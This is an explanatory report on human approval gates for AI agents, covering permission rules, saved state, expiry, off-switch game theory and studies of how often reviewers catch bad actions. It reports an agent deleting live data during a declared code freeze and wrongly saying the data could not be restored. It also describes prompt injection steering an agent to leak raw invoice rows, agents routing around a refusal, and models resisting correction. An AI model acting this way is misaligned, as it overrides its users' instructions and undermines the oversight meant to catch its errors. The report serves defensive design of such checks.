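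The Replit deletion of July 2025 also involved instructions that no code enforced. Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building an app with Replit's agent. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the live system. According to Fortune (2025), the agent deleted live data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies during the freeze. SaaStr says that it had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters and that Replit's platform could not enforce a freeze. The app's test and live versions also shared one database, so a mistake during development could affect real records.

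Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and said it "should never be possible". The agent told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data, but he recovered it himself. It also wrote that it had "panicked", but a model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause.

Replit's main remedy was to separate the two databases. Replit now documents that the agent's sessions connect to the development database, while the published app uses a separate one. Taking away access is safer than asking for approval, because no reviewer can then approve the wrong thing. But it only works for tasks that don't need the access. An assistant that sends email needs access to the mail service, so its designer needs a gate.

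### The steps of a gate

The gate runs each time the model requests a tool:

```
receive(call):
    if a deny rule matches:      return "blocked"
    if an allow rule matches:    return run(call)

    request = save(state, call, reviewers, deadline)
    show(request)
    answer = wait for a reviewer or the deadline

    if the deadline has passed:  return "expired"
    if answer is "refuse":       return "refused" and the reason
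    if answer is "edit":         call = edited call
                                 if a deny rule matches: return "blocked"

    if the facts have changed:   return "out of date"
    mark request as used
    return run(call)
```

Each `return` sends an outcome back to the model, so the agent can continue. In the meeting example, an allow rule might cover reading the calendar, and a deny rule might block email to anyone outside the company. Moving the entry and emailing the four attendees match neither rule, so those calls go to the user for approval.

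*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes the same order, in which deny rules are checked first, then allow rules, and a person decides whatever remains. Docker's *Permissions* gives this order for Docker's agents. Because deny rules come first, a permission granted later can't override a prohibition.

Claude Code adds a third kind of rule, which always requires a prompt, and checks it after the deny rules and before the allow rules. A user can therefore allow everything a calendar service offers but still require a prompt for `update_event`. In the pseudocode above, the broad allow rule would let the update through. Claude Code's fixed order has a drawback, because a narrow rule can't create an exception to a broad rule that is checked earlier. If the user denies all commands for Amazon's cloud service, an allow rule for a harmless command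 that lists files has no effect.

Calls that match no rule should go to a person, since otherwise any tool the designer forgot would run without approval. Claude Code, for example, asks for approval when it can't fully interpret a command, and always does so for commands longer than 10,000 characters.

Rules that compare text are easy to get wrong. A Claude Code rule against `git push`, which uploads code, doesn't match the same command with an option between the two words. Anthropic warns that such a rule "isn't a security boundary" and recommends a sandbox for restrictions that must hold. Rules that check structured arguments are more dependable. The `send_email` function has a separate field for the recipient, so the harness can check the address against a list however the model words the message.

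### Saving the state during a long wait

The simplest gate keeps the program running while it waits for somebody to press a key. That works if the user is at the computer, but a restart loses the request. For longer waits, the harness saves the conversation, the results of completed steps and the pending call to permanent storage. It can then shut down and start again when the answer arrives.

LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents, makes an action wait with a function called `interrupt`. LangChain, which makes LangGraph, says the function saves the agent's state and waits indefinitely. To continue, the developer's program supplies the answer and the identifier of the saved conversation. If the program supplies a new identifier instead, LangGraph starts again with an empty state.

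OpenAI's Agents SDK works similarly. *Human-in-the-loop* explains that the run pauses, returns a list of pending approvals and can resume later from the same state. If one agent has called another as a tool, the inner agent's requests appear in the outer agent's list, so the application has only one list to check.

Resuming an agent after a pause can repeat actions it has already taken. LangGraph divides an agent into units called nodes, and after a pause it reruns the whole node from the beginning. Suppose one node emails Ana and then asks the user whether to email Ben. When the user answers, the node starts again and Ana gets a second copy of her email. LangChain advises developers to put actions like sending an email after the pause or in a separate node.

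LangGraph also implements the pause as an exception, the mechanism programs use to report errors. If a developer puts the approval request inside a general error handler, the handler catches the exception before it reaches LangGraph, and the agent doesn't pause. Depending on the code that follows, the agent might then take the action without approval. A developer can test for this with a simulated email service by leaving a request unanswered and checking that no email is sent.

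Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* describes another way to avoid repeated work. In Cloudflare's Code Mode, the model writes a short program that calls several tools. When the program reaches a tool that needs approval, the system records the tool and its arguments and stops. After approval, it reruns the same program but takes the results of completed calls from a log, so only the approved call and later ones run.

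### Tying the approval to one action

An action can change after the reviewer approves it but before it runs. To prevent this, the harness should save the exact call, show the reviewer that copy, and run the same copy. It can also store a *hash*, a short code calculated from the function's name and arguments. Changing one character of an address produces a different hash, so the harness can recalculate the hash just before execution and ask for approval again if it differs.

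The harness shouldn't ask the model to write the call a second time. Because the model samples its output, a rewritten email might have different wording or even a different recipient. LangGraph reruns the paused node from the start when the graph resumes, so the model should write the draft in an earlier node.

The answer also has to reach the right request. OpenAI says an ordinary approval in its toolkit applies to one tool call, identified by its ID. When a LangGraph node asks several questions, LangGraph matches the answers to them by order, so LangChain tells developers not to skip or reorder the questions.

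If the reviewer edits the call, the harness should check the new version against the deny rules, because the reviewer might correct Ben's address and accidentally choose one outside the company. Some companies handle approvals in a separate system. LangChain advises them to make a changed request a new job, so that nobody can alter the original through the reviewer's answer.

An unchanged call can still be out of date, so the gate rechecks the facts after the wait. LangChain recommends this for outside information such as prices or stock levels. If Friday at eleven is no longer free, the harness returns "out of date" and the model can propose another time. Claude Code makes a similar but smaller check when it opens an approved file, confirming that the path still leads to the location it checked before.

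### Expiry and single use

An approval request needs a deadline for the answer, and the approval itself needs an expiry time. In Cloudflare's example for expense claims, the program schedules a reminder after four hours and a referral to a manager after 24 hours. If nobody answers within seven days, it stops with an error and doesn't process the claim.

A seven-day deadline would be too long for the emails about Friday's meeting, which are useless once the meeting has started. The harness could set the deadline at Thursday noon, when the attendees can still rearrange their day. If the user approves the emails on Monday but the mail service is down until Wednesday, the harness should ask again before sending them, because the user's plans may have changed.

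Each approval should also work only once. Otherwise, a user who taps "Approve" on a phone and again on a laptop might send Ana the same email twice. The harness can prevent this by marking the request as used before it runs the call. If it crashes between those two steps, the email may go unsent, but marking the request after the call could lead to a duplicate. A delayed email usually does less harm than a second copy, though for an emergency alert the delay might be worse.

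### Who may answer

The saved request should specify who can approve it. Users can approve their own emails, but a company may want someone other than the requester to approve a payment. The harness has to confirm that the answer came from the specified approver, normally by checking their login.

Cloudflare's example code leaves verifying the approver's identity to the developer. Its approval function takes the approver's name as an argument, and the button in the example always supplies "admin". In a real system built this way, anyone who can call the function could enter any name. Another example requires several approvers and rejects a second approval from the same user ID. This stops one person from approving twice only if callers can't choose their own IDs.

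The agent shouldn't be able to answer its own approval requests. If approval links arrive in an inbox that the agent manages, it could open one itself, by mistake or because of a prompt injection. A phone app with a separate login avoids this if none of the agent's tools can reach the app.

Cloudflare's example also records who made each decision, when and why. It describes this record as immutable, although nothing in the table's definition prevents later changes. The record doesn't include the call's arguments. If Chloe complained about an email, the company could find out that the user had approved something on Tuesday, but not whether it was that email. Saving the call or its hash with the decision would let the company check.

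### After a refusal

A refusal without a reason gives the model little information about what to change. If the user rejects an email because the hour is wrong but doesn't say so, the model may change the greeting and try again. In Claude Code, the user can add a comment when refusing, and the program passes it to the model as the reason before the agent continues. If the user refuses without a comment in the main conversation, Claude Code stops and waits for further instructions.

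The agent may also reach the refused result through a different action. Suppose the user refuses the four emails because the change is still confidential. If the assistant then moves the calendar entry with automatic notices switched on, the attendees find out anyway. To prevent this, a designer could have the gate hold `update_event` for the rest of the task once the user refuses `send_email`.

Repeated requests also need a limit, because a reviewer who has refused nine times may approve the tenth request just to stop the prompts. OpenAI's toolkit lets the developer extend a refusal to all later calls to the same tool in that run. For the meeting, this could block too much, since a user who rejected a badly worded draft probably still wants to send a corrected one.

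### How far "always allow" reaches

Standing approvals vary in which actions they cover and how long they last. OpenAI explains that the `always_approve` setting in its toolkit covers every call to the same tool for the rest of the run. If the user chose it for the email to Ana, the assistant could send any text to any address until the run ended, unless another check stopped it.

Claude Code's standing approvals for commands are usually narrower but last longer. If the agent wants to run a project's tests with `npm test`, the user can choose to skip prompts for commands that begin with `npm test`. Claude Code normally saves this rule for future sessions in the same repository (the project's code and its history). Approvals for changing files last only until the session ends.

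Claude Code offers a standing approval only when the prompt can show everything the approval would allow. If the agent joins several commands, the program saves separate rules for the parts that need approval, so allowing the combination doesn't allow other commands the agent might add to it later.

The interface can still grant more permission than the user intended. Before version 2.1.235 of Claude Code, pressing Shift+Tab while writing a comment on a file prompt approved the action for the rest of the session and discarded the comment, even if it was an objection.

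Other software on the computer may also affect the gate. Claude Code lets users add *hooks*, small programs that check a call before it runs. A hook can block a call, but its approval doesn't override a deny or ask rule, as Anthropic's developer guide explains. Add-ons called mods can approve a call that a deny rule refuses, unless an organisation manages the settings or the user is logged in through a Team or Enterprise plan. Anyone who installs a mod on a personal account is therefore trusting it not to bypass their deny rules.

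For the office assistant, a useful standing approval would let it email four named people about the budget meeting until Friday. The harness can check the addresses and the date exactly. It can't check the topic of a free-text message as reliably, so the user would still be accepting some risk that an email strays from the budget meeting.

### Current implementations compared

Unlike the other systems, the Model Context Protocol connects agents to tools but doesn't run the agent. Its *elicitation* feature lets a tool's server request information from the user during a call. Cloudflare distinguishes a form, for information that isn't sensitive, from a link to a separate page, where the user might make a payment or authorise access to an account. There, the outside service can check the user's identity itself.

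Elicitation isn't enough as an approval gate, because the server's developer decides whether to ask, and a careless or malicious developer may never do so. The program that connects to the server therefore needs its own gate. OpenAI says its toolkit has a `require_approval` setting for this purpose. Claude Code applies its permission rules to tools from outside servers.

The table compares the systems according to their own documentation in late 2026, except that the entry for elicitation follows Cloudflare's.

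| System | What makes an action wait | How it waits | How far one approval reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | An ask rule, or in Manual mode a sensitive call that no rule allows | Shows a prompt in the session | One call, the session (file changes) or future sessions in the repository (commands) |
| LangGraph | An interrupt that the developer adds to the code | Saves the state and waits without a time limit | One interrupt, unless the developer writes a broader rule |
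| OpenAI Agents SDK | A setting on the tool, either fixed or decided for each call | Pauses the run and returns the pending calls | One call, or one tool for the rest of the run |
| Model Context Protocol elicitation | A request from the tool's server | The connecting program shows the request, usually for minutes | The server's request |
| Cloudflare Workflows | An approval step in the workflow | Saves the task for months or longer, with an optional deadline | One waiting workflow |
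| Cloudflare Code Mode | A setting on the tool | Saves the call and later replays the program | The pending action |

Claude Code is a finished product, so its users mostly write rules and answer prompts. The toolkits provide a way to pause the agent but leave more of the gate for the developer to build. In LangGraph, for example, the developer has to decide where to interrupt the agent, add any deadline, and check that information from before the pause is still correct. Two products built with the same toolkit can therefore differ greatly in how well their gates work.

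The office assistant's user may be away for hours, so the approval prompt shouldn't depend on an open session. LangGraph, OpenAI's toolkit and Cloudflare Workflows can all hold the emails until the user returns. With any of them, the developer should test the gate by leaving one request unanswered, approving another twice, answering from the wrong account and changing the calendar during the wait. None of these tests should produce an unapproved or duplicate email.

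## When is asking a person worth the cost?

A gate can stop every action it is meant to stop and still be set up badly. For example, if the assistant has to wait for approval before each calendar check, the user loses more time than the assistant saves. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Eric Horvitz, 1999) proposes that an agent should act, ask or do nothing depending on which option has the highest *expected utility*. An option's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

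### Act, ask or do nothing

Horvitz's test case was LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft's email program Outlook. When the user opened an email, LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on the estimate, it opened the calendar with a proposed appointment, asked whether the user wanted one, or did nothing.

The calculation needs a value for each option when the user wants the action and when they don't. These values are invented, but use Horvitz's scale from 0 to 1:

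| Option | User wants it | User doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0.3 | 0.9 |

If the probability that the user wants an appointment is 50%, acting is worth 0.5, asking 0.8 and doing nothing 0.6, so LookOut should ask. The thresholds are the probabilities at which two options are worth the same. Asking is better than doing nothing above 25%, and acting is better than asking above 87.5%.

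The thresholds depend on the circumstances. If the user is concentrating on other work, an unwanted question might be worth only 0.5, and LookOut should stay silent unless it is more than 40% sure. The upper threshold rises when a mistake would be worse. If acting wrongly meant sending an unwanted email, worth −50 on the same scale, the agent would need to be 99.8% sure before acting without asking.

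LookOut could make some wrong guesses without much harm because it only opened windows and filled in fields, and the user edited and saved the result. When LookOut couldn't identify a day, it showed the whole week. Horvitz recommends that an uncertain agent do less but get it right. An office assistant can do the same by drafting an email without sending it.

Timing also affects how disruptive a question is. Horvitz found that people spent longer on long messages before they were ready to schedule anything, so LookOut waited longer to offer help for those messages.

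### Adding a reviewer who makes mistakes

Horvitz gives asking a fixed value in each case, which leaves no explicit place for a wrong answer. A reviewer may approve a harmful action or refuse a good one. The rule below adds those errors. It is the report's own simple model, not a published result. Asking is better than acting without asking when:

p·d·L > c + (1 − p)·f·V

- p is the probability that the proposed action is wrong.
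- d is the share of wrong actions that the reviewer stops.
- L is the loss from a wrong action.
- c is the cost of interrupting the reviewer.
- f is the share of right actions that the reviewer refuses.
- V is the value of a right action.

The left side is the average loss the reviewer prevents. The right side is the loss asking causes, from the interruption and from good actions the reviewer mistakenly refuses. The unsafe approval rate is 1 − d.

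Suppose the assistant wants to send an email. There is a 2% chance that the email is wrong, and a wrong email takes 500 minutes to fix. Asking a reviewer takes one minute, and the reviewer refuses 5% of good emails, each worth five minutes of work. Asking therefore loses an average of 1 + 0.98 × 0.05 × 5 minutes, or about 1.2 minutes.

| Wrong emails stopped (d) | Loss prevented | Price of asking | Better of asking and acting |
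|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9.0 | 1.2 | Asking |
| 14% | 1.4 | 1.2 | Asking, barely |
| 5% | 0.5 | 1.2 | Acting |

Asking a reviewer breaks even with sending the email unreviewed when the reviewer catches about 12% of bad emails. That figure is misleading because the rule leaves out Horvitz's third option, doing nothing. With these numbers, sending without asking gains 4.9 minutes from good emails and loses 10 from bad ones, averaged over all emails, for a net loss of 5.1. A reviewer who catches 14% of the bad ones only reduces the loss to 4.9, so the assistant should leave the email unsent, and the user can write it or go without. Asking beats doing nothing only if the reviewer catches at least 64% of bad emails. The next section covers experiments on how many mistakes reviewers catch in practice.

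If a calendar change takes ten minutes to fix, even the best reviewer in the table would prevent only 0.18 minutes of loss, so the assistant should make the change without asking. Asking a poor reviewer also becomes less worthwhile as agents improve. If the assistant's error rate fell from 2% to 1%, a reviewer who caught 14% of errors would prevent 0.7 minutes of loss, but the review would still take 1.2 minutes.

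The rule treats each prompt separately, but approval fatigue means that extra prompts make people check the others less carefully. Suppose a user gets one important prompt a day and catches 90% of errors, then starts getting 20 trivial prompts as well and catches only 50%. The important prompt now prevents 5 minutes of loss instead of 9, so the trivial prompts lose the user 4 minutes a day on top of the time spent answering them. A designer who counts only the seconds needed to click "approve" will set c too low.

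### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a similar comparison to study whether an agent would let a person stop it. In the game, a robot is considering an action, and a person can switch the robot off. The robot can act immediately and bypass the person, announce the action and wait, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. Its objective is to do what is best for the person. It is uncertain how good the action would be, but the person knows.

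Suppose the robot believes the action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the robot waits and the person judges perfectly, the action goes ahead only if it is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a perfectly rational person's decision is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be good or bad. The advantage is the smaller of the expected gain that the person lets through and the expected loss that they block. Here the gain is 6 and the loss is 4, so waiting is worth 4 more than the next best option. The robot benefits because the person's decision gives it information about what they want.

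People also make mistakes. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, derive a formula that works for any beliefs and error rates. If the person judges wrongly with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, waiting in this example is worth:

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

At an error rate of 20%, waiting is worth 4. At 40%, it is worth 2, the same as acting. Above 40%, the robot does better by ignoring the person. This comparison is the earlier rule with c = 0 and L = V = 10. If the person approves everything, waiting is also worth 2, so the robot gains nothing by waiting.

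When the good and bad outcomes are equally large, as here, a robot that expects the action to be good will wait for a person's approval only if the person is less likely to be wrong than it is. If the robot is 99% sure, the person must err less than 1% of the time. Acting without approval is sometimes sensible. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the toddler an off switch. But an overconfident agent would also act without waiting for a competent adult.

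Designers can't solve this by making the agent as uncertain as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that an agent with more doubt than the evidence justifies is more willing to wait but less useful, and that it loses more usefulness when it has more actions to choose from.

### Objections to the game

The game assumes that the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about what the person wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if there are other sources, the robot might disable the switch, learn from those sources and then decide for itself. An office assistant has many other sources, including years of the user's email.

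The robot also needs a reasonably accurate model of the person. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites work by Ryan Carey showing that a robot with wrong initial beliefs about the person's values or rationality may still resist correction, even though its designers built it to be uncertain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues are fairly generous in assuming that people rarely make mistakes when a lot is at stake. But in an approval prompt, a serious mistake such as the wrong Ana's address can be easy to miss.

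Wängberg and colleagues model a person who makes mistakes as someone who sometimes tries to make the outcome as bad as possible. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) calls this counterintuitive. The model fits a tired reviewer poorly, but that doesn't affect the arithmetic above, which uses only the probability of each mistake.

A more serious problem for approvals is that the person in the game knows whether the action is good, while a real user may not. An office assistant's user knows which meeting they meant, but the assistant may have read an email that the user hasn't. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) therefore gives each side private information. The person knows what they want, the agent knows something about the quality of its proposal, and each has to decide how far to rely on the other.

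The original off-switch game also has only one decision, and the agent loses nothing by asking. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), which includes the off-switch game as a special case, the agent chooses between acting and asking over many steps. It learns from rewards when to ask, and doesn't need to be uncertain about the person's values. That is closer to how a developer might train an assistant to ask, but the result depends on whether the rewards reflect the real downsides of each choice.

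Current language agents don't necessarily calculate expected utility before they act, so these results don't predict how a particular product will behave. The results apply most directly when the agent itself decides whether to ask. A gate in the harness holds the call whatever the agent decides, unless the agent finds a way around it.

### Tiers by reversibility and impact

Few designers can put a number on every loss, so many sort actions into tiers instead. Huang and Zhou classify actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage they would do if wrong. For the office assistant, the tiers might look like this:

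| | Low impact | High impact |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo | Act: add a private reminder | Act and report at once: move a small team's meeting |
| Hard to undo | Ask once for a group of actions: send routine emails to a colleague | Ask every time: email 200 clients |

The tiers are a rough substitute for L in the earlier rule. They are easy to explain, and the harness can enforce them without input from the model. But they leave out the probability of a mistake and the reviewer's ability to catch it. An assistant that has sent 500 correct emails to clients would still have to ask about the next one, even if the user had stopped reading the approval prompts.

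Sorting actions by function name is also too crude, because `send_email` can reach one colleague or 200 clients. Finer tiers solve that problem but take more work to maintain, as Huang and Zhou point out. Sorting mistakes can block harmless actions or let harmful ones through without a prompt.

Small actions can also add up. Deleting one old draft does little harm, but an agent could delete 3,000 of them one at a time without leaving the lowest tier. Huang and Zhou recommend separate limits on total damage, such as spending caps and a maximum number of calls in a given period.

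### Conformal prediction

An agent can also ask only when it is unsure what the user means. It then needs a way to decide how much confidence is enough. In *Robots That Ask For Help* (2023), Allen Ren and colleagues used *conformal prediction*, a statistical method that sets the cut-off from past cases with known answers. In one example, someone asks a robot to put the bowl in the microwave when a metal bowl and a plastic one are on the counter. The language model rates several possible actions, and the robot asks for help if more than one scores above the cut-off.

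Suppose the office assistant's designer has 99 past requests and knows which meeting the user meant in each. The designer wants the correct meeting to be among the plausible options at least 90% of the time. For each request, the designer records the model's confidence in the correct meeting, then ranks these figures from highest to lowest and uses the 90th, say 0.25, as the cut-off.

For a new request, the model gives the budget meeting a score of 0.62, the planning meeting 0.30 and a third meeting 0.08. Two options are above the cut-off, so the assistant asks which one the user meant. If the scores were 0.91, 0.06 and 0.03, only one option would be above the cut-off, and the assistant would go ahead without asking.

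The 90% target holds even if the model's confidence is inaccurate. If the model had often given the correct meeting a low rating in the past, the cut-off would be lower, so more options would remain and the assistant would ask more often.

However, the guarantee depends on new requests resembling the old ones. It can fail when the user changes jobs, and prompt injection is worse because an attacker chooses text to mislead the model. The target is also an average, so an assistant that was right about 90 routine requests and wrong about ten unusual ones would meet it, even if only the unusual ones mattered. The basic method also doesn't distinguish harmless mistakes from disastrous ones. If only one option remains, the assistant acts on it, whatever the stakes.

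### Timing checks in long tasks

In a task with many steps, checking only at the end can mean redoing most of the work, but checking each step takes too long. For *When Should Users Check?* (2025), Zhou, Roy and colleagues first watched eight people supervise three commercial agents. Seven disliked checking only at the end. When a result looked wrong, they usually went back through the agent's steps from the beginning, found the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it and waited while it redid the rest.

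Zhou and colleagues turned this pattern into a model that chooses the checkpoints with the lowest expected time. Each step has its own probability of success, and one mistake makes every later step wrong. For each possible next checkpoint, the program adds up:

- the time to check the result
- if it is correct, the expected time for the rest of the task
- if it is wrong, the time to find the first mistake, correct it and redo the affected steps, plus the expected time to finish from there

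The program weights the last two by their probabilities. It starts at the end of the task and works backwards, so at each step it has already computed the best schedule for the remaining steps.

In the main experiment, 48 people supervised simulated agents that filled shopping carts, edited images or played a cooking game. The model used assumed success rates of 87.5% to 93% per step, which give about a one-in-three chance of finishing a task of 8 to 16 steps without a mistake. With the model's checkpoints, people took 229 seconds per task on average, 13.5% less than the 265 seconds they took when they checked only at the end. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the checkpoints.

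Checkpoints reduced the time by about 29% when the mistake came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. This supports checking the assistant's choice of meeting before the assistant does anything else.

The average probably overstates how much time the schedule would save in ordinary use, because the paired trials all appear to have contained a planted mistake. In a task without a mistake, extra checkpoints only add time. The experiment also compared the schedule only with checking at the end, so it doesn't show whether a simpler schedule, such as one check halfway through, would work as well.

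The model counted only time, so it suits filling a shopping cart better than sending an email that can't be undone. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, even when the agent seems reliable. The model also depends on people recognising a mistake when they check, but participants in the earlier study missed an existing error in 5 of 40 trials.

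### When the agent's confidence is wrong

All of these calculations except the tiers need an estimate of how likely the agent is to be right. An agent is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its results. For example, of the actions it rates as 95% likely to be right, about 95% are.

Poor calibration can stop an assistant from asking when it should. In the email example, the true error rate was 2%, and asking a good reviewer took 1.2 minutes and prevented 9 minutes of loss. If the assistant estimates its error rate at 0.2%, it calculates that asking would prevent only 0.9 minutes of loss, less than the time asking takes, so it sends the email without asking. This wastes nearly eight minutes per email on average. An underconfident assistant asks about emails that are almost certainly fine, which takes just over a minute each time, in addition to the effect on the user's attention.

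Benchmark scores are a poor basis for the estimate because agents often do worse on real tasks. Zhou and colleagues suggest starting from a benchmark and updating the estimate with experience. If the benchmark counts as nine successes and one failure, the estimate starts at 90%. If three of the next ten steps fail, it falls to 16 out of 20, or 80%. But the program can count only the failures that somebody notices. If the user misses two of the three, the program records 18 successes out of 20, and the estimate stays at 90%. A careless reviewer therefore makes the agent look more reliable, which leads to fewer checks.

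An average success rate is also weak evidence about whether a particular action is right. If the assistant has misunderstood the request, its confidence may still be high because nothing seems inconsistent. A successful prompt injection can also leave its confidence high.

For this reason, it is safer to use the agent's confidence to add prompts than to remove them. The assistant could ask about an ordinary calendar change when it is unsure which meeting the user meant, but the harness would hold an email to 200 clients for approval even if the assistant rated it 99.9% likely to be right.

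## Do people catch bad actions when asked to approve them?

In the email example, asking a reviewer was better than leaving the email unsent only if the reviewer caught at least 64% of the bad emails. Recent experiments on approval requests have measured catch rates from 14% to 76%. The rate seems to depend on what reviewers are shown, how many prompts they have already answered and how often they encounter bad proposals.

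### One dangerous command among routine prompts

The largest of these experiments comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which announced that an automated check would replace most of the product's approval prompts. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text had changed, so approving it was harmless. The vendor recorded each answer.

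The testers blocked the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases (13.6%) and approved it in the other 86.4%. Anthropic's automated check is a *classifier*, a program that sorts proposed actions into those that may run and those that may not. It blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only 6 that the classifier allowed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have blocked 943 commands (89.6%), compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone.

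The share of dangerous commands that testers blocked also fell, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Approval fatigue would produce this pattern, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous prompt at random. If it didn't, the testers who saw it late may have differed from the rest. For example, they may have clicked through prompts quickly from the start.

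Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in the result. It doesn't report how often the classifier blocked harmless actions in this experiment, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The testers had little reason to be careful, because they weren't working on their own code and may have assumed that nothing they approved in a test environment could do real damage. The same people might catch much more than 13.6% on their own computers.

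### A permitted step that completes a forbidden task

Anthropic's testers could have recognised the danger from the prompt alone. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) studies requests where that may be impossible. In its example, a user has an agent reconcile supplier invoices. The external auditor should receive only the totals. A note from one supplier contains a prompt injection, which leads the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor.

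The file in that request contains what the user said not to send, but the request doesn't show this. The user has allowed the agent to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the filename is unremarkable. Hossain and colleagues call this a *cumulative* violation, because a reviewer can recognise it only by connecting the request to earlier steps. A transfer to a forbidden recipient would be a *local* violation, because a reviewer could recognise it from the request alone.

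They designed an approval screen for such cases, the Cumulative Consent Ledger. It quotes the user's original restriction and lists the exact tool, file and recipient. Text directly above the buttons states that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and would now send it to the auditor. The screen also highlights the two earlier events that this statement is based on, and the reviewer can open them. It leaves the reviewer to judge whether sending the file would break the user's rule.

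To test the design, Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media communities. Each volunteer used one of four interfaces, with 20 people per interface, and made 12 decisions after two practice rounds, for a total of 960 decisions. The scenarios involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing. Half of the proposals each volunteer saw were harmful.

| What the reviewer saw | Harmful proposals approved | Legitimate proposals refused | Median decision time |
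|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 66 of 120 (55.0%) | 10 of 120 (8.3%) | 16.3 seconds |
| The same, plus the exact arguments | 52 of 120 (43.3%) | 12 of 120 (10.0%) | 23.4 seconds |
| The same, plus the user's restriction and a full log in time order | 39 of 120 (32.5%) | 15 of 120 (12.5%) | 38.6 seconds |
| The ledger, with the log's facts organised around the consequence | 29 of 120 (24.2%) | 17 of 120 (14.2%) | 33.2 seconds |

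Compared with volunteers who had the short description, those with the log approved 27 fewer harmful proposals and those with the ledger approved 37 fewer. Most of the improvement therefore came from giving reviewers more facts. The difference of ten between the ledger and the log is weak evidence that organising the facts around a consequence helps. After adjusting for differences between scenarios and people, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the ledger lowered the unsafe approval rate by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log. Their 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the ledger may have had no advantage over the log.

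The ledger's advantage in speed is a little clearer. People decided about five seconds faster with the ledger than with the log, with an interval from 0.1 to 11 seconds. With either screen, they took at least twice as long as with the short description.

Reviewers who saw more information also refused more legitimate proposals, 17 with the ledger and 10 with the short description. We can weigh this against the harmful proposals they stopped by putting both rates into the earlier email example. If reviewers performed as they did in this study, asking for approval without showing the history would be worse than having no email function. The short description would lose an average of 1.3 minutes per email compared with not sending any, and adding the exact arguments would reduce the loss to 0.3 minutes. With the log, there would be a gain of 0.4 minutes, and with the ledger, 1.2 minutes.

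This calculation uses catch rates from a study with several weaknesses. Hossain and colleagues didn't publish their analysis plan before collecting the data, and they describe the analysis as exploratory. They also don't say whether they assigned people to interfaces at random, so the groups may have differed from the start. Each group had only 20 people, so a few unusually careful volunteers could noticeably change a result.

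The ledger also didn't help with the most complicated cases. When a violation depended on a connection across several steps, volunteers approved 7 of 30 harmful proposals whether they saw the ledger or the log. Hossain and colleagues suggest that one statement may be too short to explain how data passed through several files. They showed volunteers only correct statements. They point out that a confident but wrong statement could mislead reviewers, and nobody knows yet how often reviewers would notice the error.

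### Clearer explanations and false confidence

An explanation can make people more confident in their judgement without improving it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found this with Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser and records its steps in a *trace* of text and screenshots. They ran three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

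The first study shows that a small error can make an agent's answer wrong. Participants asked the agent how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium, and 10 of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. Most often, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and estimated it, which happened six times. Only three participants noticed, and they still didn't get the right answer.

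In the second study, participants judged finished answers using a summary. They recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to evidence, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between summaries, so these figures don't show that the checklist caused the higher rate. But several participants who accepted a wrong answer said the agent's process had looked reasonable. A flowchart shows that process but can hide a mistake within a step.

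Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then built a new screen around the checklist and compared it with the ordinary trace. Each of 12 new participants judged four answers with each screen, half of them wrong. Participants judged 35 of 48 answers correctly with the ordinary trace (72.9%) and 37 with the new screen (77.1%). The averages reported for each kind of judgement imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each screen, so the new one did not help them catch more errors. The improvement came from rejecting two fewer right answers.

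When participants accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident in it with the new screen, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6 with the ordinary trace. Participants who caught an error took an average of 230 seconds with the new screen and 271 with the ordinary trace, but the interval for this difference includes zero.

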